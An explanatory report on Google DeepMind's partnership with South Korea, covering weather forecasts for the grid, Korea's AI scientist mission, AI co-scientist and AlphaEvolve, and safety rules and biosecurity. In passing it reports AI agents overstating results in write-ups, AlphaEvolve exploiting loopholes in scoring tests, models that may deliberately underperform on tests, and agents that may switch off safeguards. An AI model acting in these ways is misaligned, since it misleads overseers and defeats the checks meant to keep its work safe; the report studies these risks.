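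Grid operators have to keep supply equal to demand every second. If clouds arrive earlier than expected, other power stations or batteries must replace the lost solar power, so the operator pays to keep some of them ready. Korea can't import electricity when it runs short, because its grid has no connection to a neighboring country's.

Suppose Korea has 30 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels and the day-ahead forecast for noon has a typical error, or standard deviation, of 2.4 GW. Errors in forecasting demand and everything else add a typical 1.5 GW. All these numbers are assumptions for the example. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the reserve needed to cover 99% of shortfalls is:

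2.33 × √(2.4² + 1.5²) = 6.6 GW

A forecast with 20% less solar error would cut that error from 2.4 to 1.92 GW and the reserve to 5.7 GW. That frees about 0.9 GW, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The reserve falls by 14% rather than 20% because better weather data don't reduce the other errors in this example.

An ensemble forecast could save more by showing which days are risky. On a clear day, the solar error might be 0.8 GW, and 4 GW of reserve would be enough. When a weather front crosses the country, the error might be 3.5 GW, and the operator would need almost 9 GW. A fixed reserve of 6.6 GW is more than the operator needs on the clear day, but too little to be safe when the front crosses.

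It is unclear whether WeatherNext 3 would deliver a 20% gain in Korea. Its developers scored sunlight forecasts against ECMWF's own short-range values, not against measured sunlight or the output of solar farms. They also withheld one of the model's solar variables, direct sunlight under a clear sky, because it performed much worse than expected. The Korean grid operator could settle the question by comparing the forecasts with its own production records. (DeepMind also sees uses in energy for AlphaEvolve.)

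### What do Korean institutes already have?

The Korea Meteorological Administration (KMA) already has its own forecasting models. It has run a global physics-based model since 2020, and since 2025 its forecasters have used an AI model that predicts rain up to six hours ahead from radar images. In August 2026, its new advisory committee met to discuss a Korean prediction model (주, 2026, *기상청, ‘3기 수치예보 자문위원회’ 구성…학·연 전문가와 ‘K-기상예측모델’ 논의*). On 9 and 10 November, KMA's research institute and KAIST, one of DeepMind's planned partners, held their first international workshop on foundation models for weather and climate (주, *글로벌 기상전문가, 기상·기후 AI 파운데이션 모델 연구 성과 논의*).

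KMA needs 108 more GPUs for its AI research and borrows more than 80% of the ones it uses, according to 김 (2026), in *[단독] 기상청 AI, GPU 10장 중 8장 ‘남의 것’*. It has to reapply for the borrowed GPUs every six or twelve months, and research can stop for months each time. The shortage equals about 1.4% of the 8,000 GPUs that the science ministry has promised for AI in science.

Korean researchers have also gone beyond WeatherNext's 15-day range with KIST-Ocean, a model from the Korea Institute of Science and Technology (KIST) that predicts global ocean temperature, currents and salt content down to 600 meters. It works in five-day steps and can cover about 200 days in seconds on one GPU, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 바다 기후변화 예측한다*. In tests it reproduced the main stages of the strong 2015 El Niño, the Pacific warming that shifts weather around the world. The ocean changes slowly and drives much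 of the variation between seasons, so forecasting it is closer to climate prediction than anything DeepMind named for Korea. The agreement covers "weather and climate", but a 15-day model can't be used to estimate how much hotter Korean summers will be in 2050.

There seems to be no announced joint project between KMA and DeepMind as of early December 2026.

### Who would own the work?

K-Moonshot has no weather or climate mission, so no program director has a forecasting target to meet. The closest item in the ministry's February draft is a planned earth science foundation model. It would combine observations and simulations to learn how parts of the Earth system affect one another, and would serve both research and public needs. The draft sets no accuracy target for the model and names no lead institute. It proposes basing the models for individual fields on Korea's own foundation models,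 which would leave DeepMind's systems as something to learn from or compare against.

The science ministry signed the agreement, but it doesn't run the weather service or the grid. KMA belongs to the climate and energy ministry, which also oversees electricity. The science ministry could therefore pay for a model that KMA's forecasters never adopt. In the United States, the National Hurricane Center's parent agency, NOAA, works with Google directly, so the people who issue the warnings help test the model. The natural arrangement for Korea would make KMA responsible for any work on typhoons and rain and the grid operator responsible for the solar and wind forecasts, with the science ministry supplying money and computing.

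KMA could begin without waiting for the working group. DeepMind released the code and weights of WeatherNext 2 and the cyclone model in August, and allows weather agencies to adapt them and use them for real forecasts. KMA could train them further on Korean data and run them on its own machines. WeatherNext 3 is available only as finished forecasts through Google's cloud. In its terms, Google calls it experimental and warns users not to rely on it alone for safety. KMA could still score those forecasts against Korean rain gauges. A fair test would use dates after 30 June 2026, when the model's training data end. That period includes most of last summer's rain and typhoons.

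## How does DeepMind fit into Korea's plan to build an AI scientist?

In its April post, DeepMind offers to support only one Korean research project by name, the AI scientist mission. The offer concerns AI co-scientist, which proposes and ranks hypotheses. The ministry wants a system that also runs the experiments and decides what to study next.

### A colleague first, then an institute director

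In the ministry's February draft, the mission has two stages. By 2030, researchers and AI should be designing hypotheses and carrying out experiments together. By 2035, the AI should be making discoveries entirely on its own, and the ministry hopes some will be worthy of a Nobel Prize.

Two government-funded institutes, ETRI and KISTI, do most of the building. They are to quickly put together a platform of many cooperating agents, which the Center will then run and improve. ETRI is also responsible for a foundation model that can interpret the text, figures and data in scientific papers, and KISTI for collecting and cleaning research data.

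The draft also includes less ambitious agents that would reach researchers sooner. Some would send them new papers, match them with grants, suggest partners or put reports into the required format. Others would help design drug candidates or analyze materials. Most Korean scientists would probably notice the paperwork agents before any other part of the mission.

A newer plan appeared on 1 September. 이데일리's *2028년 연구동료·2035년 연구소장급···'한국형 AI 과학자' 속도내나* (2026) describes a Korean AI scientist that would be a "research colleague" by 2028 and reach the level of a research institute director by 2035. If "colleague" means roughly what the February draft meant by joint work, the first deadline has moved forward by two years.

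The second target is harder to interpret than "fully autonomous discovery", which is vague but would at least let an outsider check whether a person had intervened. An institute director chooses problems, divides money between them and stops projects that aren't making progress, but rarely runs experiments. It can take a decade to tell whether a director has done the job well.

The mission seems to have no public budget. When the ministry advertised for a new program director in August, the duties included designing and securing budgets for missing technologies, according to Asia Business Daily, so much of the money had apparently not yet been secured. The director will work within the Center until July 2029, long enough to answer for the 2028 target but not the 2035 one. The Center's head had been filling in, and it is unclear whether the ministry appointed a new director in September as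 planned.

Funding related to the mission is modest. The ministry's six scientific model projects have 22.5 billion won, little more than half of the 42 billion won that investors had put into the start-up of the first director, Lee Min-hyeong, according to Digital Today.

The teams beyond ETRI and KISTI are also unclear. KAIST SGVR Lab's *Selected for Two InnoCORE Research Initiatives* describes an "AI Meta-Scientist" project that also aims for the level of a research institute director, by combining foundation models, reasoning and software that coordinates them. The September plan uses the same phrase, which suggests a connection but doesn't confirm one.

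The ministry is also looking for ideas through a contest called the AI Co-Scientist Challenge Korea, which has no apparent link to DeepMind's similarly named product. UNIST describes two tracks. In one, contestants do research with commercial AI and submit a paper and logs of their AI use. In the other, they build their own research agents, and ten teams get help with computing costs. The top prize in each track is 5 million won (about $3,500), but the winning agent builders can move on to support programs worth about 500 million won a year. Under the February draft, the ministry will connect the best entries to the autonomous system.

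### Closing the loop

The ministry's design is a closed loop. A reasoning engine trained on scientific papers forms a hypothesis, a self-driving laboratory tests it, and software analyzes the result and uses it to form the next hypothesis. No step requires a person to be present, so the laboratory can work around the clock.

The simplest version searches for a good recipe. Suppose robots are making solar cells and the software has three recipes to choose from. It predicts the efficiency of each and also estimates how uncertain the prediction is. A common rule adds the two numbers and tests the recipe with the highest total. (All the figures are invented.)

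| Recipe | Predicted efficiency | Uncertainty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28.0% | 0.5 | 28.5 |
| B | 27.0% | 2.0 | 29.0 |
| C | 24.0% | 1.0 | 25.0 |

The robots make B, even though A is predicted to do better, because B could turn out to be much better than expected. If B reaches only 25.5%, the software lowers its predictions for similar recipes and probably tries A next. It usually finds a good recipe after a few dozen rounds, with far fewer experiments than testing every combination would take.

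This kind of loop already works, but a person chooses what to vary and measure. If the cells fail because the laboratory is humid on rainy days, and humidity isn't one of the chosen variables, the software can keep adjusting the recipe without finding the cause. An AI scientist would have to identify humidity as a possible cause, request a sensor and change the experiment.

Robots can also make errors in analysis worse, because in a closed loop the next hypothesis builds on the mistaken result. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023), Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab in California had made 41 of 58 target inorganic compounds in 17 days. Calculations from DeepMind had helped to choose the targets. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Josh Leeman and colleagues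 re-examined the data and concluded that the laboratory had not made any new materials. The software had misread X-ray patterns, and many of the "new" compounds were probably known ones whose atoms were arranged less neatly than the calculations assumed.

A more recent and more successful example came from OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. In February 2026, they reported that GPT-5, a general language model, had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then tested. The best mixtures cut the cost of making the protein by about 40% compared with the previous best. People still prepared materials and looked after the equipment, and the result covers only one protein. But the mixtures could be judged by cost per gram of protein, which is easy to measure, rather than by whether people found the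 idea interesting.

Korea plans to start with self-driving laboratories for biology and materials. Since April, the ministry has been building automated facilities to test AI-designed drug candidates, according to *3대 메가 프로젝트 총력, 한국형 챗GPT 올해 나온다* (정, 2026). The draft would have every such laboratory send its data automatically to the Center's platform, under common quality standards. It also calls for Korean companies to sell complete laboratories as packages of equipment, agents and data systems. The quality standards deserve more attention than the packages, given what happened in California.

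### How does AI co-scientist choose a hypothesis?

AI co-scientist handles the first part of the loop. A scientist writes down a research goal in ordinary language, with any constraints, and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses and suggested experiments. Juraj Gottweis, Wei-Hung Weng, Alexander Daryin and colleagues introduced it in *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025). Its agents are copies of Gemini with different instructions and tools, rather than a new model trained for science. A supervisor program decides how much computing each agent gets.

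1. The **generation** agent searches the literature and drafts hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between experts.
2. The **reflection** agent reviews each draft. It looks for errors, checks whether the idea is already in print and breaks it down into assumptions that it can examine separately.
3. The **proximity** agent groups similar hypotheses, which helps to remove duplicates and arrange useful comparisons.
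4. The **ranking** agent compares hypotheses two at a time in a tournament.
5. The **evolution** agent combines, simplifies or rewrites the leading ideas. The new versions have to enter the tournament too, so a bad rewrite can't displace a good original.
6. The **meta-review** agent looks for criticisms that keep coming up and adds them to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

The tournament uses Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. Each hypothesis starts at 1200. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and B has R_B, the expected chance that A wins is:

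E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, a hypothesis rated 1400 has a 76% chance of beating one rated 1200 (E = 0.76), so it gains about 8 points if it wins and loses about 24 if it doesn't. An upset therefore changes the ratings more than an expected result does. The top candidates go through longer simulated debates, while weaker ones get a single comparison.

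An obvious weakness is that Gemini both writes the hypotheses and judges the matches between them, so a high rating reflects the model's assessment of its own work. Gottweis and colleagues checked the ratings on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were right more often, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. That is reassuring, but it's weaker evidence that the ratings work for questions nobody has answered yet. Specialists also judged the output for 11 research goals, giving it average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

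### Three laboratory tests

The first laboratory test looked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer. Specialists picked five drugs from the system's proposals to try on leukemia cells, and three worked. Binimetinib, a melanoma drug, was effective in one type of cell at 7 nanomolar, a concentration that could plausibly be reached in a patient. One of three less obvious candidates, an experimental compound called KIRA6, also worked, though much better in some cells than in others.

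Many drugs kill cancer cells in a dish but do little for patients. Binimetinib wasn't much of a surprise either, because it blocks a protein called MEK, and doctors had given another MEK blocker, selumetinib, to leukemia patients years earlier, with modest results. Because specialists chose the five drugs, it's also hard to say how much of the success rate is due to the system.

The second test has the best design of the three because it included a human competitor. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, wanted drugs for liver fibrosis, the scarring that can lead to liver failure. AI co-scientist suggested three kinds of target, all involved in switching genes on and off, and Peltz chose two other targets himself. His group then tested drugs for all five on small pieces of liver tissue grown from human cells. Drugs for two of the system's three targets reduced the scarring without obvious harm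 to the tissue, while neither of Peltz's choices worked. Yuan Guan and colleagues reported in *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (2025) that one of the drugs, vorinostat, reversed most of a change in DNA packaging linked to the disease.

The sample is tiny, at two out of three against none out of two. Steven O'Reilly, a fibrosis researcher at the company Alcyomics, also told *New Scientist* that the drugs were already known to act against scarring and that he saw nothing new.

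The third test is the best known. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London had spent about a decade studying a family of small DNA elements found in many species of bacteria. The elements build their own protein shells but need a tail to enter a new cell. Penadés's team had found, but not yet published, that the elements take tails from many kinds of virus, and that the tail determines which bacteria they can enter. The researchers gave AI co-scientist a short description of the puzzle. Two days later it returned five hypotheses, the first of which matched the team's finding.

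*New Scientist* then pointed out that the same team had published a paper in 2023 about these elements taking tails from viruses, and that the system had been able to use it. Penadés accepted that all the pieces had been published, though in scattered places, and said the system had put them together. The "decade" is a little misleading too, since the researchers spent much of it discovering the elements and doing the experiments that proved the answer.

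The system can still be useful. Connecting scattered hints is a large part of science, and a researcher in Daejeon would benefit from getting the right idea in two days instead of six months. But we can't tell from the tests how often the system is right, because there is no matching record of the research goals for which it produced nothing good. A Korean laboratory that adopts it will need to know that rate more than it needs another example of success. The laboratory should test every suggestion if one in three works, but it may be better off with its own ideas if only one in fifty does.

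### AlphaEvolve and the need for a score

AlphaEvolve avoids having a model judge its own ideas, but it works only on a narrower kind of problem. Alexander Novikov, Ngân Vũ, Marvin Eisenberger and colleagues described it in *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a test that runs the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then prompts Gemini with a few of the best programs so far to generate changes. It runs each new version, records the score, and adds the good ones to a database from which it draws the next examples. It also keeps some programs that differ from the best ones, because refining a single approach can stop producing gains. Most changes make the program worse or break it, but the test filters out those versions within seconds or minutes.

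The best-known result concerns multiplying square matrices, tables of numbers that computers multiply constantly in graphics, simulations and AI. The schoolbook method needs 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications for two 4-by-4 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, by adding some entries together first. A 4-by-4 matrix can be treated as a 2-by-2 matrix of smaller matrices, so using his method twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

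AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 multiplications that also works for complex numbers. It did this by improving a program that searches for such methods, scoring the program by the smallest number of multiplications it could find. Anyone can check the answer by multiplying it out.

The saving of one multiplication compounds when the method is applied repeatedly to larger tables. For a 4,096-by-4,096 table, six rounds take 49⁶, or 13.8 billion, multiplications with Strassen's method and 48⁶, or 12.2 billion, with the new one, about 12% fewer. In practice the gain would be smaller or nonexistent, because the extra additions and the movement of data also take time. The result matters more as evidence that the system can improve on something experts had studied for decades.

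Other results were useful right away. A scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve recovers about 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The same gain on the 8,000 GPUs the ministry has promised for AI in science would equal the capacity of about 56 GPUs.

The method depends on a score that a computer can calculate, because AlphaEvolve may try thousands of programs, too many for a person to grade. Laboratory experiments are usually too slow. A robot running one a day would need 27 years for 10,000 attempts. The score also has to be right, because the search will exploit any gap in it. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched or improved on the best known answers to many of them, but it was also very good at finding loopholes in carelessly written tests,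 such as loose rounding.

Some K-Moonshot missions have obvious scores to offer, though each leaves something out.

| Mission | Possible automatic score | What the score leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Speed and power use of a simulated circuit | Whether a factory can make the chip reliably |
| Quantum computer | Errors that remain after correction in a simulation | Noise that the simulation doesn't include |
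| Fusion reactor | Stability of the plasma in a virtual reactor | Damage to the walls over years of use |
| Rare earths | Predicted strength of a new magnet | Cost, and whether the material can exist |
| Drug development | Predicted binding to a target | Whether patients get better |

Chips look like the best place to start, because designers already have trusted simulators and Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own chips. Fusion could follow if the planned virtual reactor, which will draw on data from Korea's KSTAR experiment, is accurate. For drugs, AlphaEvolve would mostly help improve the software that chemists use.

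### What is DeepMind offering to do?

Google DeepMind offers to support the ministry's AI Scientist Project, presumably the K-Moonshot mission, with "joint research exploration and technical advisory" on how best to integrate AI co-scientist. It doesn't offer joint development of the Korean system or free use, and it doesn't specify a number of staff or a date. The offer also doesn't cover AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind lists separately among the models that Korean institutions might use through the AI Campus.

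It is a small promise, but it fits what the ministry wants. Under the February draft, Korea would first bring in private companies' technology and services while its institutes develop more advanced systems for the longer term. The draft mentions connecting commercial agents, the institutes' own agents and the winners of the contest. AI co-scientist could be one of the commercial agents, perhaps alongside competitors.

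Advice on integration could also be valuable, because AI co-scientist produces text, and a robot can't do much with text. If it suggests that a little cerium would let a magnet keep its strength at high temperatures, someone, or some program, has to turn this into perhaps twelve samples with exact amounts, heating times and an order of mixing. They also have to add two samples without cerium for comparison and decide beforehand what result would count against the idea. The measurements then have to go back in a form that AI co-scientist can use to re-rank its hypotheses. Neither side could easily do this alone, since DeepMind's engineers know how their agents handle new evidence and the Korean institutes know their equipment.

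The two sides don't seem to have announced any such work by early December. The outcome of the government's talks in May about adopting AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve is not public. There is no known pilot, group of users or connection to a Korean laboratory. DeepMind is probably not responsible for all of the delay, since it would have struggled to advise on a platform while the Korean side was still filling the posts in charge of it. The mission roadmap could be the natural place to decide which outside systems the platform will use.

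### Is 2035 realistic?

In mathematics, the most ambitious part of the mission no longer looks far off. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. By the next day the proof was in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). If a Korean system had produced this proof, the ministry could reasonably have called it a discovery of the highest rank, nine years ahead of schedule.

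The ministry's basic research program for 2027 has a new category for work with AI, 송 reported in November. Researchers can apply to use AI on hard problems, to check AI proofs for errors and gaps in logic, or to study how an AI solved a problem and derive new methods from its reasoning. The last may be the most interesting, because a correct proof is of limited help with the next problem if no one understands it.

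But proofs are unusually well suited to AI. The goal is clear, the model needs no equipment, and software can reject a wrong answer at once. AlphaEvolve's problems share this advantage. In two other studies this year, AI agents did much worse at research on AI itself.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

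Kirgis and colleagues gave agents more freedom in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They had agents do all the engineering for two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents could write and run the code, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results.

The Epoch test is the more worrying of the two for Korea. A training method can be scored, so a vague goal can't have been the only problem. But each attempt was expensive, and the models had to decide which few ideas were worth trying. The same is true in a chemistry or biology laboratory, where an experiment may take a week and use up a rare sample. The inflated write-ups would do further harm in a closed loop, because the next round would build on a result that didn't exist.

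Two questions and one training method are not much evidence, and models from mid-2026 are a poor guide to those of 2030 or 2035. The gap could close quickly. Physical obstacles will last longer, because cells take time to grow and somebody has to build the robots. The 2028 target looks easy if a colleague means a system that suggests ideas, reads papers and writes code, since AI systems already do all of this. Autonomous discovery by 2035 seems likely in mathematics and computing, and quite possible in fields where robots can make and measure things in hours, such as parts of materials science. It would be surprising across all of experimental science, though less so than it would have been a year ago.

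The ministry could make the goal easier to judge by specifying what people may still do. Most people would call the AI autonomous even if a technician fixed a jammed robot. They would hesitate if a scientist chose the research question and the AI did the rest, since an institute director is supposed to choose the questions.

### Would a general model get there first?

General models could well overtake a Korean system before it is finished. AI co-scientist is an ordinary Gemini model with good instructions, GPT-5 was not built to run a biology laboratory, and OpenAI reached its proof without a national mathematics program. Companies release stronger general models every few months, so if ETRI's scientific model takes three years to build, it will have to compete with models that don't exist yet.

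Specialized models can still win where the data are unlike text. Nobody uses a chatbot in place of AlphaFold or WeatherNext, although a general model can run either of them as a tool. Korea could have an advantage of the same kind in a few areas, such as measurements from KSTAR or decades of unpublished failures in materials research. It seems much less likely to have one in general scientific reasoning, which is the ability that the companies are spending the most to improve. (Korea is also developing general-purpose models of its own, for reasons that go beyond science.)

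This is a reason to build a platform in which the reasoning model is easy to replace. The Center could then switch from Gemini to a Korean model, or any other, when a better one appeared, without changing the instructions to the robots, the records of experiments or the rules for checking results. Money spent on data and laboratories keeps its value whichever model is best, but money spent on training a reasoning model may not, unless ETRI finds something that the large companies have missed.

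It would also give the Center a way to compare systems. The institutes could set aside 50 unpublished results with no hints in earlier papers. AI co-scientist, ETRI's platform and a plain general model would each get the same background, the same computing budget and five guesses per problem. The test needs no new experiments because the institutes already know the answers. However, someone would have to search the literature carefully for hints, and the institutes would need to delay publication for a few weeks. A new program director could run the test in their first months, before the mission commits its money to one design.

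## What does the agreement do for AI safety?

The agreement's safety terms are short. Google DeepMind promised to work with the Korean AI Safety Institute on "research and best practices" but did not specify a subject, a model or a date. The ministry's plan for joint research on safety frameworks and safeguards is hardly more specific, though Asia Business Daily reports that the two sides will keep discussing test methods with the Institute.

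At the signing, Hassabis spoke of discussing international standards, which he had also raised with President Lee. Bae was more concerned about hacking. He mentioned Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at it, and said he hoped joint research with DeepMind would help keep AI safe to use. The president's office doesn't seem to have announced any specific safety work for DeepMind.

No joint test, paper or staff exchange between DeepMind and the Institute is publicly known as of early December 2026. They could be working together privately, since companies often show unreleased models to outside testers in confidence.

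The ministry got more specific terms from Anthropic, one of DeepMind's competitors. Under an MOU signed in June, the Institute and Anthropic are to evaluate the safety of AI models and autonomous agents, and the ministry wants to assess misuse risks in Korean, according to DigitalToday. Tests in Korean are useful because safeguards tested mostly in English may work less well in other languages. In May the ministry also asked OpenAI for safety assessments and joint research with the Institute, and OpenAI agreed to consider the request, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Becomes Third Country Globally to Join OpenAI GTAC*.

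### What did companies promise in Seoul?

DeepMind presents its work with the Institute as a continuation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Google, Samsung Electronics and the Korean internet company Naver, made these voluntary commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Each company agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how it would keep them below that threshold. If it couldn't, it would not develop or release the model. The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

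The companies promised to be open about how they carried out their commitments, except where information would increase risk or reveal too many commercial secrets. Each company was to give more detailed information to its home government, as Fortune (2025) explains, which for Google is the United States. Korea co-hosted the summit, but the commitments don't entitle it to Google's unpublished test results. An agreement with the Institute could have provided that access, but neither side's April account mentions it.

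Google's record on openness is mixed. Fortune reported in April 2025 that the company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the usual summary of a model's safety tests, apparently breaking its promise. The card came out about three weeks after the release. Google now publishes far more. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers biological misuse, independent testing, and whether the model recognizes tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

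### How do DeepMind's thresholds work?

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the thresholds that the company promised at the Seoul summit. The first version came out just before the summit, and version 3.1, apparently the latest, came out ten days before the Korean MOU. The framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research or undermines human control.

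DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" for these risks. For biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the critical level if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause severe additional expected harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Version 3.1 adds a lower "tracked" level for harm that is significant but not severe.

Suppose a new Gemini model does unusually well on early tests of its biology skills and crosses an alert threshold, which DeepMind sets to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. DeepMind then has to work out how close the model is to that level. If the model has reached it, the company adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests and checking users' identities, and tries to break them. It also writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is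 acceptable, which an internal body must approve before release. According to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026), Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said in July that the company had not yet reached a critical level and would not launch a model that did unless it had suitable safeguards.

The framework is looser than the Seoul promise in one respect. The signatories said they would not even develop a model whose risks they couldn't control. DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only before an outside release, so it can keep developing such a model internally if it protects the model well enough from theft. That is reasonable for misuse by outsiders, because they don't have access to the model before its release.

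DeepMind may also consider whether a competitor's model is just as capable and less well protected. This makes sense for a single release, because a terrorist blocked by Gemini's safeguards could use the other model. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a reviewer at the research organization GovAI welcomes the lower thresholds but objects that DeepMind doesn't specify who can block a release, or when and how outside experts would take part. Korea could have asked for the Institute to have a fixed role here.

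It might also have new people to deal with. About 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks were due to move from DeepMind to Google's public policy unit in September, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*. The move could make them easier for a government to reach, but their new unit also has to argue Google's case to governments.

### The Korean AI Safety Institute

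The ministry opened the Institute in November 2024 in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. It studies risks from AI's technical limits, from misuse and from loss of control, and develops ways to test for them. Its first director, Kim Myung-joo, also wanted it to help Korean AI companies by reducing risks that hurt their competitiveness, according to Asia Business Daily's *Global Solidarity and Public-Private Cooperation Hub... 'AI Safety Research Institute' Opens*. At the opening, 24 companies, universities and research bodies joined a consortium to work with it.

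South Korea's AI Safety Institute is small. About 30 of its researchers, probably most of them, attended a four-day workshop with American officials and scientists in January 2026, according to the Korea AI Safety Institute's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026). They discussed how language models and agents change the threat from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, focusing mainly on biology. The visitors included staff from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of DeepMind's biosecurity partners. The Korean institute has also worked on AI risks with an American think tank, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Putting Research into Policy Action* (2025).

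The Institute belongs to ETRI, one of the two institutes building K-Moonshot's AI scientist, so its testers can get to know that system early. But one part of ETRI may also have to tell another that its flagship project isn't safe to run. In that situation, a second opinion from DeepMind or the British institute would be useful.

The Institute can't force a company to hand over a model. Legal powers over developers belong to the ministry.

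### What does the AI Basic Act require?

The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of very powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the ministry. A decree applies these duties to systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, if they also use the most advanced technology and could have serious, widespread effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights.

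The newest Gemini models very probably exceed the computing threshold, although Google doesn't publish the figure. The biology models don't come close. AlphaFold 3's 256 training chips can each do at most about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in a number format common in AI training. Even at full speed, these chips would need

10²⁶ / (256 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁹ seconds

to reach the threshold, or about 40 years. Computing power is a poor guide to whether a model could help someone alter a virus, and the act's strictest duties therefore miss most of the specialized science models in the partnership.

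Other duties apply more widely. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label what it produces. AI in sensitive areas such as medical devices, nuclear facilities and hiring needs risk management and human supervision. The penalties are light. The ministry can order a company to correct a violation, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $21,000), and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

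The MOU adds nothing enforceable to the act. It could still lead to useful work that the act doesn't require, such as pre-release testing by the Institute or joint research on test methods. It could also cover AlphaGenome and AlphaFold, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. The working group would first have to choose such projects.

### Could the biology models help someone make a weapon?

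A model that predicts how a drug fits a protein can also help someone study a toxin. After consulting experts, Google DeepMind concluded in *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (2024) that AlphaFold 3 would not materially increase risk compared with other leading structure prediction tools. AlphaGenome is probably a poor tool for designing a virus because DeepMind trained it on human and mouse DNA.

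Combining such models with an AI agent is more worrying. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that DeepMind helped to found, describes how an agent could choose the right tool, run it and explain the output to someone without the training to do so themselves. Agents could also help experts combine several tools to design something more dangerous than they could alone. Safeguards built into a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may bypass them or switch them off. The Forum suggests restricted access, extra authorization, activity logs and human review for riskier work.

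DeepMind has described several safeguards for Gemini, the model underlying AI co-scientist. According to AI News (2026), DeepMind runs controlled trials to test whether Gemini helps people get past the steps that now stop them. It also uses automatic filters to flag risky requests as they arrive, and runs targeted searches of the logs for subtler misuse. Gottweis and colleagues reported that AI co-scientist passed all the checks in a preliminary test with 1,200 dangerous research goals.

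Companies that make DNA to order compare orders with known dangerous sequences, but AI can now help design DNA that works like these sequences but looks different. As a further safeguard, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs' *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026) proposes adapting SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-made images and text, to biological sequences. The idea is still experimental, and it would only catch sequences from models whose developers use the watermark.

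Korea's position is unclear. AI News names a few of DeepMind's biosecurity partners, including the British institute, but no Korean one. Axios reports that Google treats access for trusted researchers and governments as a "low-risk" release. The framework lets such a release skip the usual capability assessment if an internal body accepts the risk. Korean scientists who get early access to a model through the AI Campus might fall under this rule. Someone would have to decide which of them to trust, and the Institute could check a Korean laboratory more easily than Google can.

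### Robots and false results

An AI system that controls laboratory robots can cause damage even if nobody intends harm. It might heat a sealed flask until the glass breaks because the paper it relied on left out the pressure. If outsiders can send experiments to the laboratory over the internet, they may be able to do dangerous work without the skills it normally requires. The Forum also raises this risk.

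DeepMind monitors what its agents do, but neither side seems to have published rules on what a robot may do on an AI's instructions. Basic rules would be fairly easy to introduce. The robots' control software could enforce limits on temperature, pressure and chemicals, and a person could approve anything outside them. Since agents may switch off safeguards they can reach, the limits should be on a separate machine that the AI can't change. Human approval would make the laboratory slightly less autonomous than the ministry wants by 2035, though most experiments wouldn't need it.

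False results are a more likely problem than an accident or an attack. As an invented example, suppose an AI scientist tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true. Its experiments confirm 80% of the true ones and, by chance, 5% of the false ones. That gives 40 real discoveries and about 48 false ones, so more than half of the reported discoveries are wrong. If the robots repeat each of these 88 experiments independently, about 32 real discoveries and two or three false ones remain. The repeats add about 9% to the number of experiments and wrongly reject about eight real discoveries.

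Repeating an experiment doesn't reveal a mistake that happens every time, as with the misread X-ray patterns at the A-Lab. Another laboratory has to check the result with a different method to catch such a mistake.

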